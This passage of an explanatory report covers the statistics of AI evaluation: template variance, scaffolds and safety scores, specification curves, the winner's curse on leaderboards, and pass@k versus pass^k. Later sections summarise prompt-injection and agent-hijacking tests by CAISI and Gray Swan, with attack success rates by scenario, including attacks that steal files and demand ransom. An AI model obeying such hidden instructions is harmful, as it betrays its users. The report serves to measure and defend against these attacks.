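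Running every template on every item is expensive, so Maia Polo and colleagues run a small, balanced sample of the combinations and predict the rest. Their simplest model gives each template a quality θ and each item a difficulty β, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

An item that many templates fail gets a high β, so a template isn't penalised for being assigned hard items. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, this method estimated the quantiles for 100 templates with about as many evaluations as running two templates in full. Extreme quantiles needed more data than the median, which is a drawback for safety work, where the low quantiles matter most.

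The team also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Within a subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. The highest and lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve usually lie about five standard deviations apart, so a 10-point gap implies a standard deviation of only about 2 points. Averaged over all subjects, the differences between templates were relatively small. Templates that did well for one model often did poorly for another, and no template was good for all models.

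In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) later applied the same idea to the wording of the answers. They trained English and Spanish models on the same texts, translated for the Spanish models, yet standard multiple-choice scoring put the two more than 2 points apart. Scoring every answer option, right or wrong, by its most favourable phrasing cut the gap to less than 1 point. This method tests whether a model knows a fact in any form, while averaging over phrasings tests how reliably it recognises the fact. The paper also cites Brittlebench, a 2026 study in which rewording questions without changing their meaning lowered leading models' scores by up to 12% and changed the models' order in most comparisons.

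### Scaffolds and answer formats in safety tests

Most of this evidence comes from tests of knowledge and skill, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolds and answer formats affect safety scores. Its hypotheses and analysis plan were registered before data collection. The main study put 2,617 items to six models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. The items came from four sources: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set of sycophancy questions (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), and XSTest and OR-Bench combined (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones).

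Every model answered every item directly and through three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, lets the model reason and call simple tools before answering. The second adds a critic, which is another copy of the model that reviews the draft answer. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results. After exclusions, including 2,000 responses from the wrong version of Gemini, 60,112 scored responses remained.

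Pooled over models and tests, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, against 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the critic were within the 2-point margin the study had set in advance as too small to matter. The safe share was 7.3 points lower with map-reduce than with direct responses (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

These averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The pooled change was only 0.4 points, so a developer who relied on it would have misjudged the effect by about 17 points for Opus 4.6 and 18 points for Llama 4.

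Map-reduce lowered scores partly because, when Gringras traced what the workers received, the answer options were almost always missing, which turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. On 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items, a repaired version gave the workers the options and an instruction to consider them. It recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. Because the repair made both changes at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

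The lost options raised the question of how much the answer format alone matters. Gringras tested this in a smaller experiment that gave five models multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 items. Gringras designed it after seeing the scaffold results and labels it exploratory. The experiment also included two comparison sets that do not measure safety: MMLU and some factual questions about AI.

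| Test | Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The top scorer on sycophancy changed with the question format. GPT-5.2 scored highest in the multiple-choice version, with 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1%, and Opus 4.6 scored highest in the open-ended version, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

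These item sets are small, though. The interval for the ten factual questions runs from −16 to +15 points. If the TruthfulQA items vary about as much, the interval for 30 of them extends roughly 9 points either way, which easily includes zero. The sycophancy difference is too large to dismiss as noise from a small set of items.

A more serious limitation is that the two formats had different scorers. A program extracted the chosen letter from each multiple-choice answer, while another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. If the judge is lenient, open-ended scores will be higher even if the models behave identically. An AI audit of 30 open-ended BBQ responses found no lenient verdicts, but the sample was small and came from the test with the smallest safety gap, so it can't rule out leniency on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 also agreed with the recorded scores on 179 of 198 responses,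 but these came from the main study rather than the format experiment. The 5 to 20 points therefore measure the combined effect of changing the format and the scorer. Gringras acknowledges this and suggests that people rescore the responses without knowing the original verdicts.

The worry about scoring is well founded. An earlier version of the paper used a keyword search to classify responses as refusals. Compared with the judge's verdicts, the keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

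### Specification curves

Even with all the responses, Gringras had to decide whether to count an unreadable answer as unsafe, and whether to include Opus 4.6, which had helped to build the evaluation software. Reasonable analysts could disagree about both. A *specification curve* shows how much a conclusion depends on such decisions. The analyst lists the defensible options for each decision and repeats the analysis for every valid combination of options, called a *specification*. The analyst then plots the results from lowest to highest and marks the options used for each result underneath. If all the results at one end share an option, the reader can see which decision is responsible.

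The study's main curve combines three choices of tests (all four, without sycophancy, or without the refusal items), three choices of models (all six, without Opus, or without DeepSeek), and two treatments of unreadable answers, for a total of 18 specifications. Each gives an *odds ratio*, the odds of a safe response with the scaffold divided by the odds without it. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe response in all 18 specifications, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73 and a median of 0.62, and every result was statistically significant.

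A broader, exploratory curve varied nine decisions across 384 specifications, 256 of which included map-reduce; the rest left it out by design. Map-reduce was harmful (odds ratio below 1) in 249 of the 256, and significantly so in 233. The result for the critic scaffold was much less robust. The main analysis found that the critic made responses very slightly less safe, but in about 74% of the exploratory specifications it made them significantly safer. Anyone who reported only one specification for the critic could have presented either result in good faith.

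All the specifications reuse the same responses, so 18 agreeing results are not 18 independent confirmations. The percentages also depend on which specifications are included, so adding ten trivial variants of one favourable analysis would make a result look more robust than it is. The registered plan listed 29 decisions and an expected 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, so both curves cover only part of that plan.

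A specification curve also cannot reveal an error in a choice that nobody thought to vary. In a side experiment comparing software for building agents, Gringras's scoring program read the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I. This error produced a 48-point gap between two products, which shrank to 15 points after the program was fixed. The specification curve did not catch the error. Only reading the raw responses alongside their scores revealed it.

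### Separating the sources with a mixed model

A specification curve shows the range of results but not how much of the variation comes from each source. A *mixed model* estimates this from the whole record at once. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) argues for using mixed models in AI evaluation. The report builds on the distinction between benchmark accuracy, which treats the items as fixed, and generalized accuracy, which treats them as random. It notes that two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

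Messing's model adds prompts. The version below omits its temperature terms and uses the log-odds scale of Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Let p be the probability that model m succeeds on item i under template v. Then

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + λₘ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + (αλ)ᵢₘ + (φλ)ᵥₘ

Here μ is the overall level, αᵢ is how easy the item is, φᵥ is the effect of the template, and λₘ is the effect of the model. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, (φλ)ᵥₘ is large if a template suits one model and not another. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, like a coin toss, and the randomness in that outcome is the residual, the sampling noise of the previous section. "Mixed" means the equation has both fixed and random terms. An evaluator who has chosen particular models estimates a separate λ for each. Items and templates are treated as random, so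 the main quantities of interest for them are the variances of α and φ.

Each source of variance produces a different pattern in the recorded attempts. Repeated attempts at the same item with the same template and model differ only through the residual. If a template raises scores on most items, that is a template effect. If it raises scores on some items and lowers them on others, that is an interaction between template and item. When a team deletes the attempts that used badly performing templates, the remaining templates will have more similar scores, and the statistical model will underestimate the template variance.

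The method's three main assumptions are that the templates are interchangeable members of one population, that effects add up on the log-odds scale with no interactions beyond pairs, and that the random effects are independent of one another. In practice, the software also treats each random effect as normally distributed. The worked example breaks this assumption because its tasks have log-odds of either 2.2 or 0. A plot of the estimated difficulties would show two clumps, and NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions.

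Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages, with narrower confidence intervals. The fits also showed differences that do not appear in the averages. One group of AI models averaged about 83% both on questions about reading small tables and on questions about spotting logical fallacies, but their results on the table questions were more consistent across attempts at the same question and varied more between questions. By the arithmetic of the previous section, extra attempts would help less on the table questions than on the fallacy questions.

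The largest source of variance may also be one that nobody thought to test. Messing analysed 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three language models as judges and five wordings of the judges' instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These figures don't measure how sensitive the tested models were to their own prompts. In a separate analysis of MMLU that varied the tested models' prompts, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates.

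### How far a ranking carries over to other scaffolds and tests

Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. Scaffolds can still matter, because these are shares of the variance of single safe-or-unsafe marks, most of which comes from chance and differences between items. In the worked example, templates with a standard deviation of 3 points account for 0.4% of the variance of a single mark, yet they dominate the error of a score based on 5,000 tasks. Opposite effects also cancel out in a scaffold's average effect. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, varied by 47.5 points between scaffolds. The benchmark share is large partly because some tests are harder than others: direct responses were safe 90.8% of the time on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy.

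A *generalizability coefficient* is more useful for deciding whether to trust a ranking of models. It is the variance of the true differences between models, divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance that can change their order. A value of 1 means the ranking would be the same under other scaffolds and tests, and 0 means it reflects only the conditions of the evaluation.

The coefficient depends on what the ranking is supposed to rank. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 agent episodes from nine benchmarks. For rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, the coefficients were between 0.94 and 0.99. For rankings of the models alone, they were between 0.15 and 0.84. With unlimited tasks, the coefficient for a ranking of models approaches

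σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/number of scaffolds)

so tasks alone cannot bring it to 1 if some scaffolds suit some models better. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing with 300 tasks, unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient from 0.148 to only 0.153. Most of the nine benchmarks had results from just two scaffolds, however, so the estimates of how much scaffolds matter are themselves very uncertain.

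Gringras calculated a reliability coefficient of 0.251 for a single safety score averaged over the four tests and four scaffolds. Taken at face value, this means three quarters of the variation between models' overall scores would come from the particular tests and scaffolds. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, because the calculation uses only five models. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy items and falls to 0 if the excluded responses are put back. The study therefore can't establish whether a combined safety score is reliable, which is reason enough not to base a release decision on it. Much of the uncertainty arises because different models do well on different tests, so adding more items from the same four tests would not remove it. Gringras projects that even 12 tests and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

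## How much does reporting the best of several runs inflate a score?

Suppose the team in the worked example runs its 500 tasks ten times, changing only the sampling seed, and publishes the highest score. The model's true safe rate on those tasks is 70%, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.84 points. On average, the published score will be 72.8%. If the team needs 72% to release the model, its best run will reach that threshold about four times in five, even though the true safe rate is still 70%.

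Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most.

### The expected maximum of k scores

Take k runs of equal quality whose scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Measure each score in standard deviations above the true rate. The probability that one run falls at or below x is then Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. The best run falls at or below x only if all k runs do, which has probability Φ(x)ᵏ. Differentiating gives the density of the best score, k φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹, where φ is the bell curve itself. The expected best score is therefore

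Eₖ = ∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

For two runs this equals 1/√π, or 0.56. For ten runs, numerical integration gives 1.54. Multiplying 1.54 by 1.84 gives the 2.8 points of inflation in the worked example.

| Runs to choose from | Expected best score (standard deviations above the true rate) | Inflation in the worked example (points) | Chance that the winner's 95% interval misses the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
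| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.7 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.6 | 92% |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few runs. Going from ten runs to a hundred adds only about one more standard deviation. The size of the inflation depends on the bell curve, but some inflation occurs even without it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proves that the best of two or more independent scores from the same distribution is too high on average whenever chance affects the scores at all. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the lowest of ten runs is 2.8 points too low on average, so reporting it would make a model look safer on a test for a dangerous capability.

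The last column of the table shows why the best run's ordinary confidence interval is wrong. For a single run on these 500 tasks, a 95% interval extends 1.96 × 1.84, or 3.6 points, to either side. A run has a 2.5% chance of scoring so high that its interval lies entirely above the true rate. The best of ten scores that high if any of the ten does, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. The best run's interval almost never lies entirely below the true rate, because all ten runs would have to score that low.

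A larger test reduces the inflation, but the interval misses the true rate just as often because its width shrinks by the same factor. With four times as many tasks, for example, both the inflation and the width halve.

### Why correlation shrinks the bias

The candidates in a real selection usually face the same tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Luck that all the candidates share can't affect which one wins. If each score has standard deviation σ and any two scores have correlation ρ, the part that belongs to one candidate alone has variance σ²(1 − ρ), and the expected inflation is

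Eₖ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

For a claim about the whole pool of tasks, σ in the worked example is 2.05 points and ρ is 0.19, so the inflation is again 2.8 points. If ρ were 0.74, the correlation that Zhou and colleagues measured on programming puzzles, the inflation would be only 1.6 points.

Real differences in quality also reduce the bias, because a candidate that is far behind has little chance of winning by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the combined effect for public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. Their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, had 173 entries, two of them tied for first at 79.2%. If all 173 were equally good and independent, the top score would be inflated by about 4.9 points. Their estimate from the actual data was 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' scores to 78.3%.

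Even 0.9 points is large compared with the usual increase in the top score. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. Sorting noisy scores is enough to produce this inflation, even without misconduct.

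### The luckiest run and the better configuration

Unlike the choice of a seed, the choice of a prompt can really make the model safer. Let the prompts' true safe rates have standard deviation τ, and let sampling noise have standard deviation s. If both follow bell curves, the winner's expected lead over the average prompt is Eₖ × √(τ² + s²), and the share of that lead that is real is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

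If τ = 3 points, the spread assumed earlier for prompt templates, and s = 1.84, the best of ten prompts will score about 75.4%, or 5.4 points above the average. About 73% of that lead, or 3.9 points, is real, and the other 1.5 points are luck. The team was right to choose this prompt, but it should expect a safe rate of about 73.9% on these tasks rather than the 75.4% it measured. If some prompts suit these 500 tasks better than others like them, the gain on new tasks will be smaller still.

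*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of calculation. In each round of such a loop, a model proposes several rewrites, and the loop keeps the one that scores best on a small selection set. The paper compared the winner's measured gain with its gain on items not used to select it. Across nine settings, with selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the share of the gain that was real was close to what the noise model implied. The published intervals leave out variation between repeated runs of the whole loop, so the agreement may be less exact than it looks.

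### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena users see two anonymous answers and vote on which is better. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and sets the probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j to 1/(1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ)). On the site's rating scale, a chatbot with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

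*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated how many private variants companies were testing by collecting 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous chatbots who had made them. It attributed 27 private variants to Meta, in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta's total was 43 with the site's separate leaderboard for images included. Chatbots can be wrong about their own origin, so a few attributions may be mistaken. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

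The team never saw the scores of Meta's variants, so outsiders can't calculate how much Meta gained. The paper offers a simulation and a live experiment instead. Its summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second, so the two figures can't describe the same simulation. The 100 may be left over from an earlier draft.

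In the live experiment, the team submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary. Two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests the versions really did differ in performance.

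The site's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on a variance that the critics chose arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note making the operators' case, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. In the operators' simulation, choosing the best of 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes raised the score by about 11 points, a bias that fades as new votes arrive.

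By a rough calculation, luck alone adds perhaps 10 to 25 points, far less than 100, which supports the operators on this point. Against evenly matched opponents, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14. The error margins in the live experiment imply only about 1,000 votes, and with that many the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22. Still, the identical copies show that even 17 points can move a model several places on the leaderboard, and a company that may submit 27 variants has an advantage over one that submits a single model, even if its gain is real rather than luck.

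In May 2025, LMArena began marking a model's score as "provisional" until it received 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel before release (LMArena, 2025). In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site replaced this label with a "preliminary" tag for every model that had been tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants. The site has since been renamed Arena, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), keeps the tag and still lets companies test multiple variants and see the results privately. The critics had asked for a public score for every variant and a limit of, for example, three variants at a time.

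Fresh votes correct the bias, but only if they replace the old ones. If the site pools 2,000 fresh votes with 3,000 used to select the winner, about 60% of the bias remains.

### Correcting the winner's score

When the candidates are reruns of one configuration, the team can report the average of all ten runs instead of correcting the best score. This average has no selection bias, and its standard deviation on the same tasks is only 0.58 points.

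When the candidates really differ, the simplest remedy is *held-out confirmation*. The team chooses its prompt on the first 500 tasks, runs that prompt once on 500 new ones, and reports the second score. Because the new tasks played no part in the choice, the second score is as likely to be too low as too high, and the ordinary interval is valid. This works only if the team commits to reporting that score. If it tries another prompt whenever the second score is disappointing, it is selecting on the new tasks too.

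If new tasks are too expensive, the team could choose the prompt on 250 of its existing tasks and score it on the other 250, but both steps are then noisier, and the result depends on which tasks land in each half. Repeating the split many times and averaging the held-out scores reduces this dependence. However, different prompts may win on different splits, so the average measures the team's method of choosing a prompt rather than any one prompt.

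Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation without new tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 500 and rank all the models on that draw. They then subtract the top model's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. The average difference over 5,000 draws, multiplied by √(268/500) because smaller draws are noisier, is the estimated inflation. The draws have to be small so that their noise is much larger than the gaps that luck created in the original ranking, which gives nearly tied models about the same chance of ranking first.

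To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the error in the top score, averaged across benchmarks, from 2.38 points to 0.73. But the method assumes a fixed list of models. If a company privately chose its entry from 27 variants, the public scores omit the other 26, so the correction will be too small.

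A team can also keep the winner's score and widen its interval. To be at least 95% sure that the intervals for all ten candidates contain their true rates, each interval must extend 2.81 standard deviations instead of 1.96, or 5.2 points instead of 3.6 in the worked example. The winner is one of the ten, so the 95% guarantee covers its interval too, although that interval is still centred too high. The intervals are wider than necessary when most candidates were never close to winning. Statisticians have developed more specialised intervals for winners, including the zoom correction and the hybrid method, which *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) combines.

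### The SIREN protocol

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns repeated splitting into a full protocol called SIREN. It applies after a *tuner* (a program that searches for good prompts) has finished.

1. The team freezes a shortlist of the tuner's best candidates and sets aside a pool of evaluation items that the tuner never used.
2. It splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
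3. It scores every candidate on the scoring half and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Candidate k, with score sₖ, gets a weight proportional to exp(sₖ/T), where T is a setting that controls how strongly the weights favour the leader.
4. It scores the candidates on the held-out half and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.
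6. For the confidence interval, it calculates how much each item contributed to the final estimate, both directly and by shifting the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers, 2,000 times over, to see how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of items.

The last step, a *multiplier bootstrap*, takes little compute because it does not rerun the tuner or the model. It also accounts for the uncertainty in choosing a candidate, unlike the winner's ordinary interval.

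Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using 11 open-weight models, two tuners and four search budgets, for 176 combinations. They compared each method's estimate with a reference value computed from many thousands of random splits. The top candidate's score on the whole pool exceeded the reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and tuner. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. For mathematics prompts found by random search, the top score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, and SIREN did so in 42.

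These results are weaker evidence about the winner's curse than they seem, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. The main experiments set T to 1 and measure scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so a candidate that scores 0.05 higher than another gets only about 5% more weight. With six or ten candidates on the shortlist, SIREN is therefore close to a plain average. Much of the apparent bias in the top score is the difference between the best prompt and the average one.

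In one mathematics test, for example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 21.4% with the best tuned prompt, while SIREN's figure was 19.3%. A company that planned to use only the best prompt would learn little from that figure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The mean error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each led to the right verdict on tuning in 165 of the 176 cases.

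SIREN's better-supported advantage is that its intervals contain the target about as often as they should. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, picking a single winner in each split gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the target only 89.8% of the time. With SIREN's smooth weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

The mathematical guarantee requires a frozen shortlist and evaluation items that are independent of the search and of each other. The number of items must be large, while the numbers of candidates and splits stay fixed. The weights must change smoothly with the scores, which rules out picking the winner unless it has a clear lead. The guarantee also covers only the current shortlist. If the team ran the tuner again, it might get a different shortlist with a different safe rate, and SIREN's interval doesn't account for that variation.

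## Should a safety report give the best, the typical or the worst attempt?

Suppose the team in the worked example makes ten attempts at each of its 500 tasks and keeps every result. The model behaves safely in about 70% of the attempts. It behaves safely at least once on almost every task, but it behaves safely in all ten attempts on only about 17% of tasks (0.9¹⁰ is 35% for the easier half, and 0.5¹⁰ is 0.1% for the harder half). A developer could call any of these three figures the model's safety score, since they all describe the same record.

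### Matching the score to the claim

*Pass@1* is the probability that one attempt succeeds. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. A success is whatever the evaluator counts, such as a safe action or an attack that works. The attacker's pass@k equals 1 minus the defender's pass^k, because all k attacks fail exactly when the defence holds all k times.

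Pass@1 suits a claim about ordinary use, where someone asks once and takes the result. It also suits harms that add up. At an average failure rate of 0.2%, the expected number of failures in a million requests is 2,000, however they are spread across types of request. Pass@1 misleads when an attacker can retry and needs only one success.

Pass@k suits an actor who can retry and can recognise success. A hacker usually knows when an attack has worked. Someone with ten different answers to a laboratory problem may not know which one is right, so pass@10 would exaggerate how much the model helped. Pass@k is also a poor measure of good behaviour, because an assistant that left the medical records alone only once in ten attempts would still pass.

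Pass^k suits a system that must work every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. If such an agent handles 20 independent tasks a day, it gets them all right on only 12% of days. Pass^k is too harsh if a person checks each result and can easily correct it. Like the other two measures, it counts a badly formatted file and a deleted database as one failure each, so the Princeton researchers want reports to include the severity of failures.

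### Estimating the three quantities

Suppose a team makes n attempts at an item and c of them succeed. The share c/n estimates pass@1. For the other two, imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these draws, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

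pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits the first formula to Chen and colleagues' paper on the coding model Codex. Both formulas are unbiased if the attempts are independent, because any k of the n attempts are then a fair sample, and the formulas average over all such samples.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a result from AISI that shows how much the measures can differ. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, so its estimated pass@1 is 30%. For k = 3, the formulas give a pass@3 of 1 − 35/120, or 71%, and a pass^3 of 1/120, or 0.8%.

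Putting the observed rate straight into the probability formula, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ for pass@k, produces an estimate that is too low on average. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, rejects this estimate as too variable, but the main problem is bias. Take an attack that works 10% of the time, with ten attempts and k = 10. The true pass@10 is 65%, but the formula gives 49% on average. The unbiased estimate varies more, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points against 38. In a safety report, the bias makes the system look safer than it is, whether the report gives the attacker's chance of getting through or the defender's chance of holding out.

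The team also needs at least k attempts to estimate pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is a polynomial of degree k in p, and n attempts can only give unbiased estimates of polynomials up to degree n. The team therefore can't estimate pass@100 from ten attempts without making assumptions about how success rates vary. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making two to four times k attempts. That is reasonable for an average over many items, but the estimate for each item is still noisy. For the attack above, the standard deviation of the pass@10 estimate is 29 points with 20 attempts and 19 points with 40.

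Attempts are not independent if the attacker learns from each failure. The tenth attempt is then more likely to succeed than the first, so a random sample of k attempts doesn't represent a new attacker's first k. It is safer to repeat the whole attack sequence from the start and count how often it succeeds within k attempts.

An attacker could also try several different models. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) gives an estimator for the chance that at least one of k agents succeeds when each makes one attempt. It multiplies the agents' observed failure rates and subtracts the product from 1. For agents that succeed 50%, 20% and 10% of the time, the estimate is 64% (1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9).

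### Why the average success rate is not enough

Suppose a test has two tasks, and a model succeeds 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other. Its pass@10 is almost 100% on the first task and 65% on the second, for an average of 83%. Someone who knows only the average success rate of 50%, and applies it to both tasks, would calculate 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The same mistake gives a pass^10 of 0.1% instead of 17%.

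If the average success rate for one attempt is m, and attempts at the same item are independent, the average pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. It equals m if attempts at each item either always or never succeed, and reaches the upper limit if all items have the same success rate. Where it falls depends on how much the rates differ between items, which can't be determined from m alone.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in data could divert an AI agent from its user's task. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The average success rate was 57% across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.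 When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, fewer than one in a billion would fail all 25 times. The 20% that did must have had much lower success rates than the rest. For example, the figures would fit if a fifth of the attacks never worked and the others worked 71% of the time on average. CAISI found that success rates differed widely between tasks. The attacks that failed every time may still work occasionally, though, since an attack with a 1% success rate has a 78% chance of failing 25 times in a row.

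Newer results follow the same pattern. Anthropic's card reports two kinds of test with hidden instructions, both built by the security company Gray Swan. One draws on a fixed set of 1,130 attacks. The other uses an automated attacker that makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios. The table compares the observed share of successful attacks with the share expected if every scenario were equally vulnerable. The models ran without additional safeguards, though GPT-5.6 Sol's public service may have included some.

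| Test | Success in one attempt | Attempts (k) | Expected success within k if all scenarios were alike | Observed success within k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Fixed attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Fixed attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Fixed attacks, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
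| Automated attacker, coding, Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Automated attacker, computer use, Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The last two rows have nearly the same success rate per attempt but very different risks. In the coding test, about 45 successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, all 15 or so successes came from a single scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. Anthropic could concentrate on fixing that one scenario.

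A safeguard can appear to help on one measure and hurt on the other. In the coding test, with a filter that inspects incoming data, the automated attacker's success rate per attempt against the model Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios it broke rose from 8 to 11. Chance could explain both changes, but a developer could still present the experiment as a small success or a failure by publishing only one of the measures.

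### How developers choose and disclose k

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared the testing practices of seven developers. OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking challenges and *consensus@32* for multiple-choice biology questions, and it often reported pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement. Anthropic reported pass@30 for hacking challenges and pass@5 for a virology test. The institute found no mention of such choices in Google DeepMind's or Meta's reports, and the other three developers had reported no tests.

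These scores can't be compared directly. A task that a model solves one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@12 of 72% and a pass@30 of 96%. Consensus@32 takes the model's most common answer out of 32, so it exaggerates the model's existing tendency. On a question with two options, a model that is right 60% of the time will score about 87%, and one that is right 40% of the time will score about 13%. Consensus may suit biology, where a novice can ask a question many times but can't tell which answer is correct. In hacking challenges, it is usually clear whether an attempt succeeded, so pass@k fits better.

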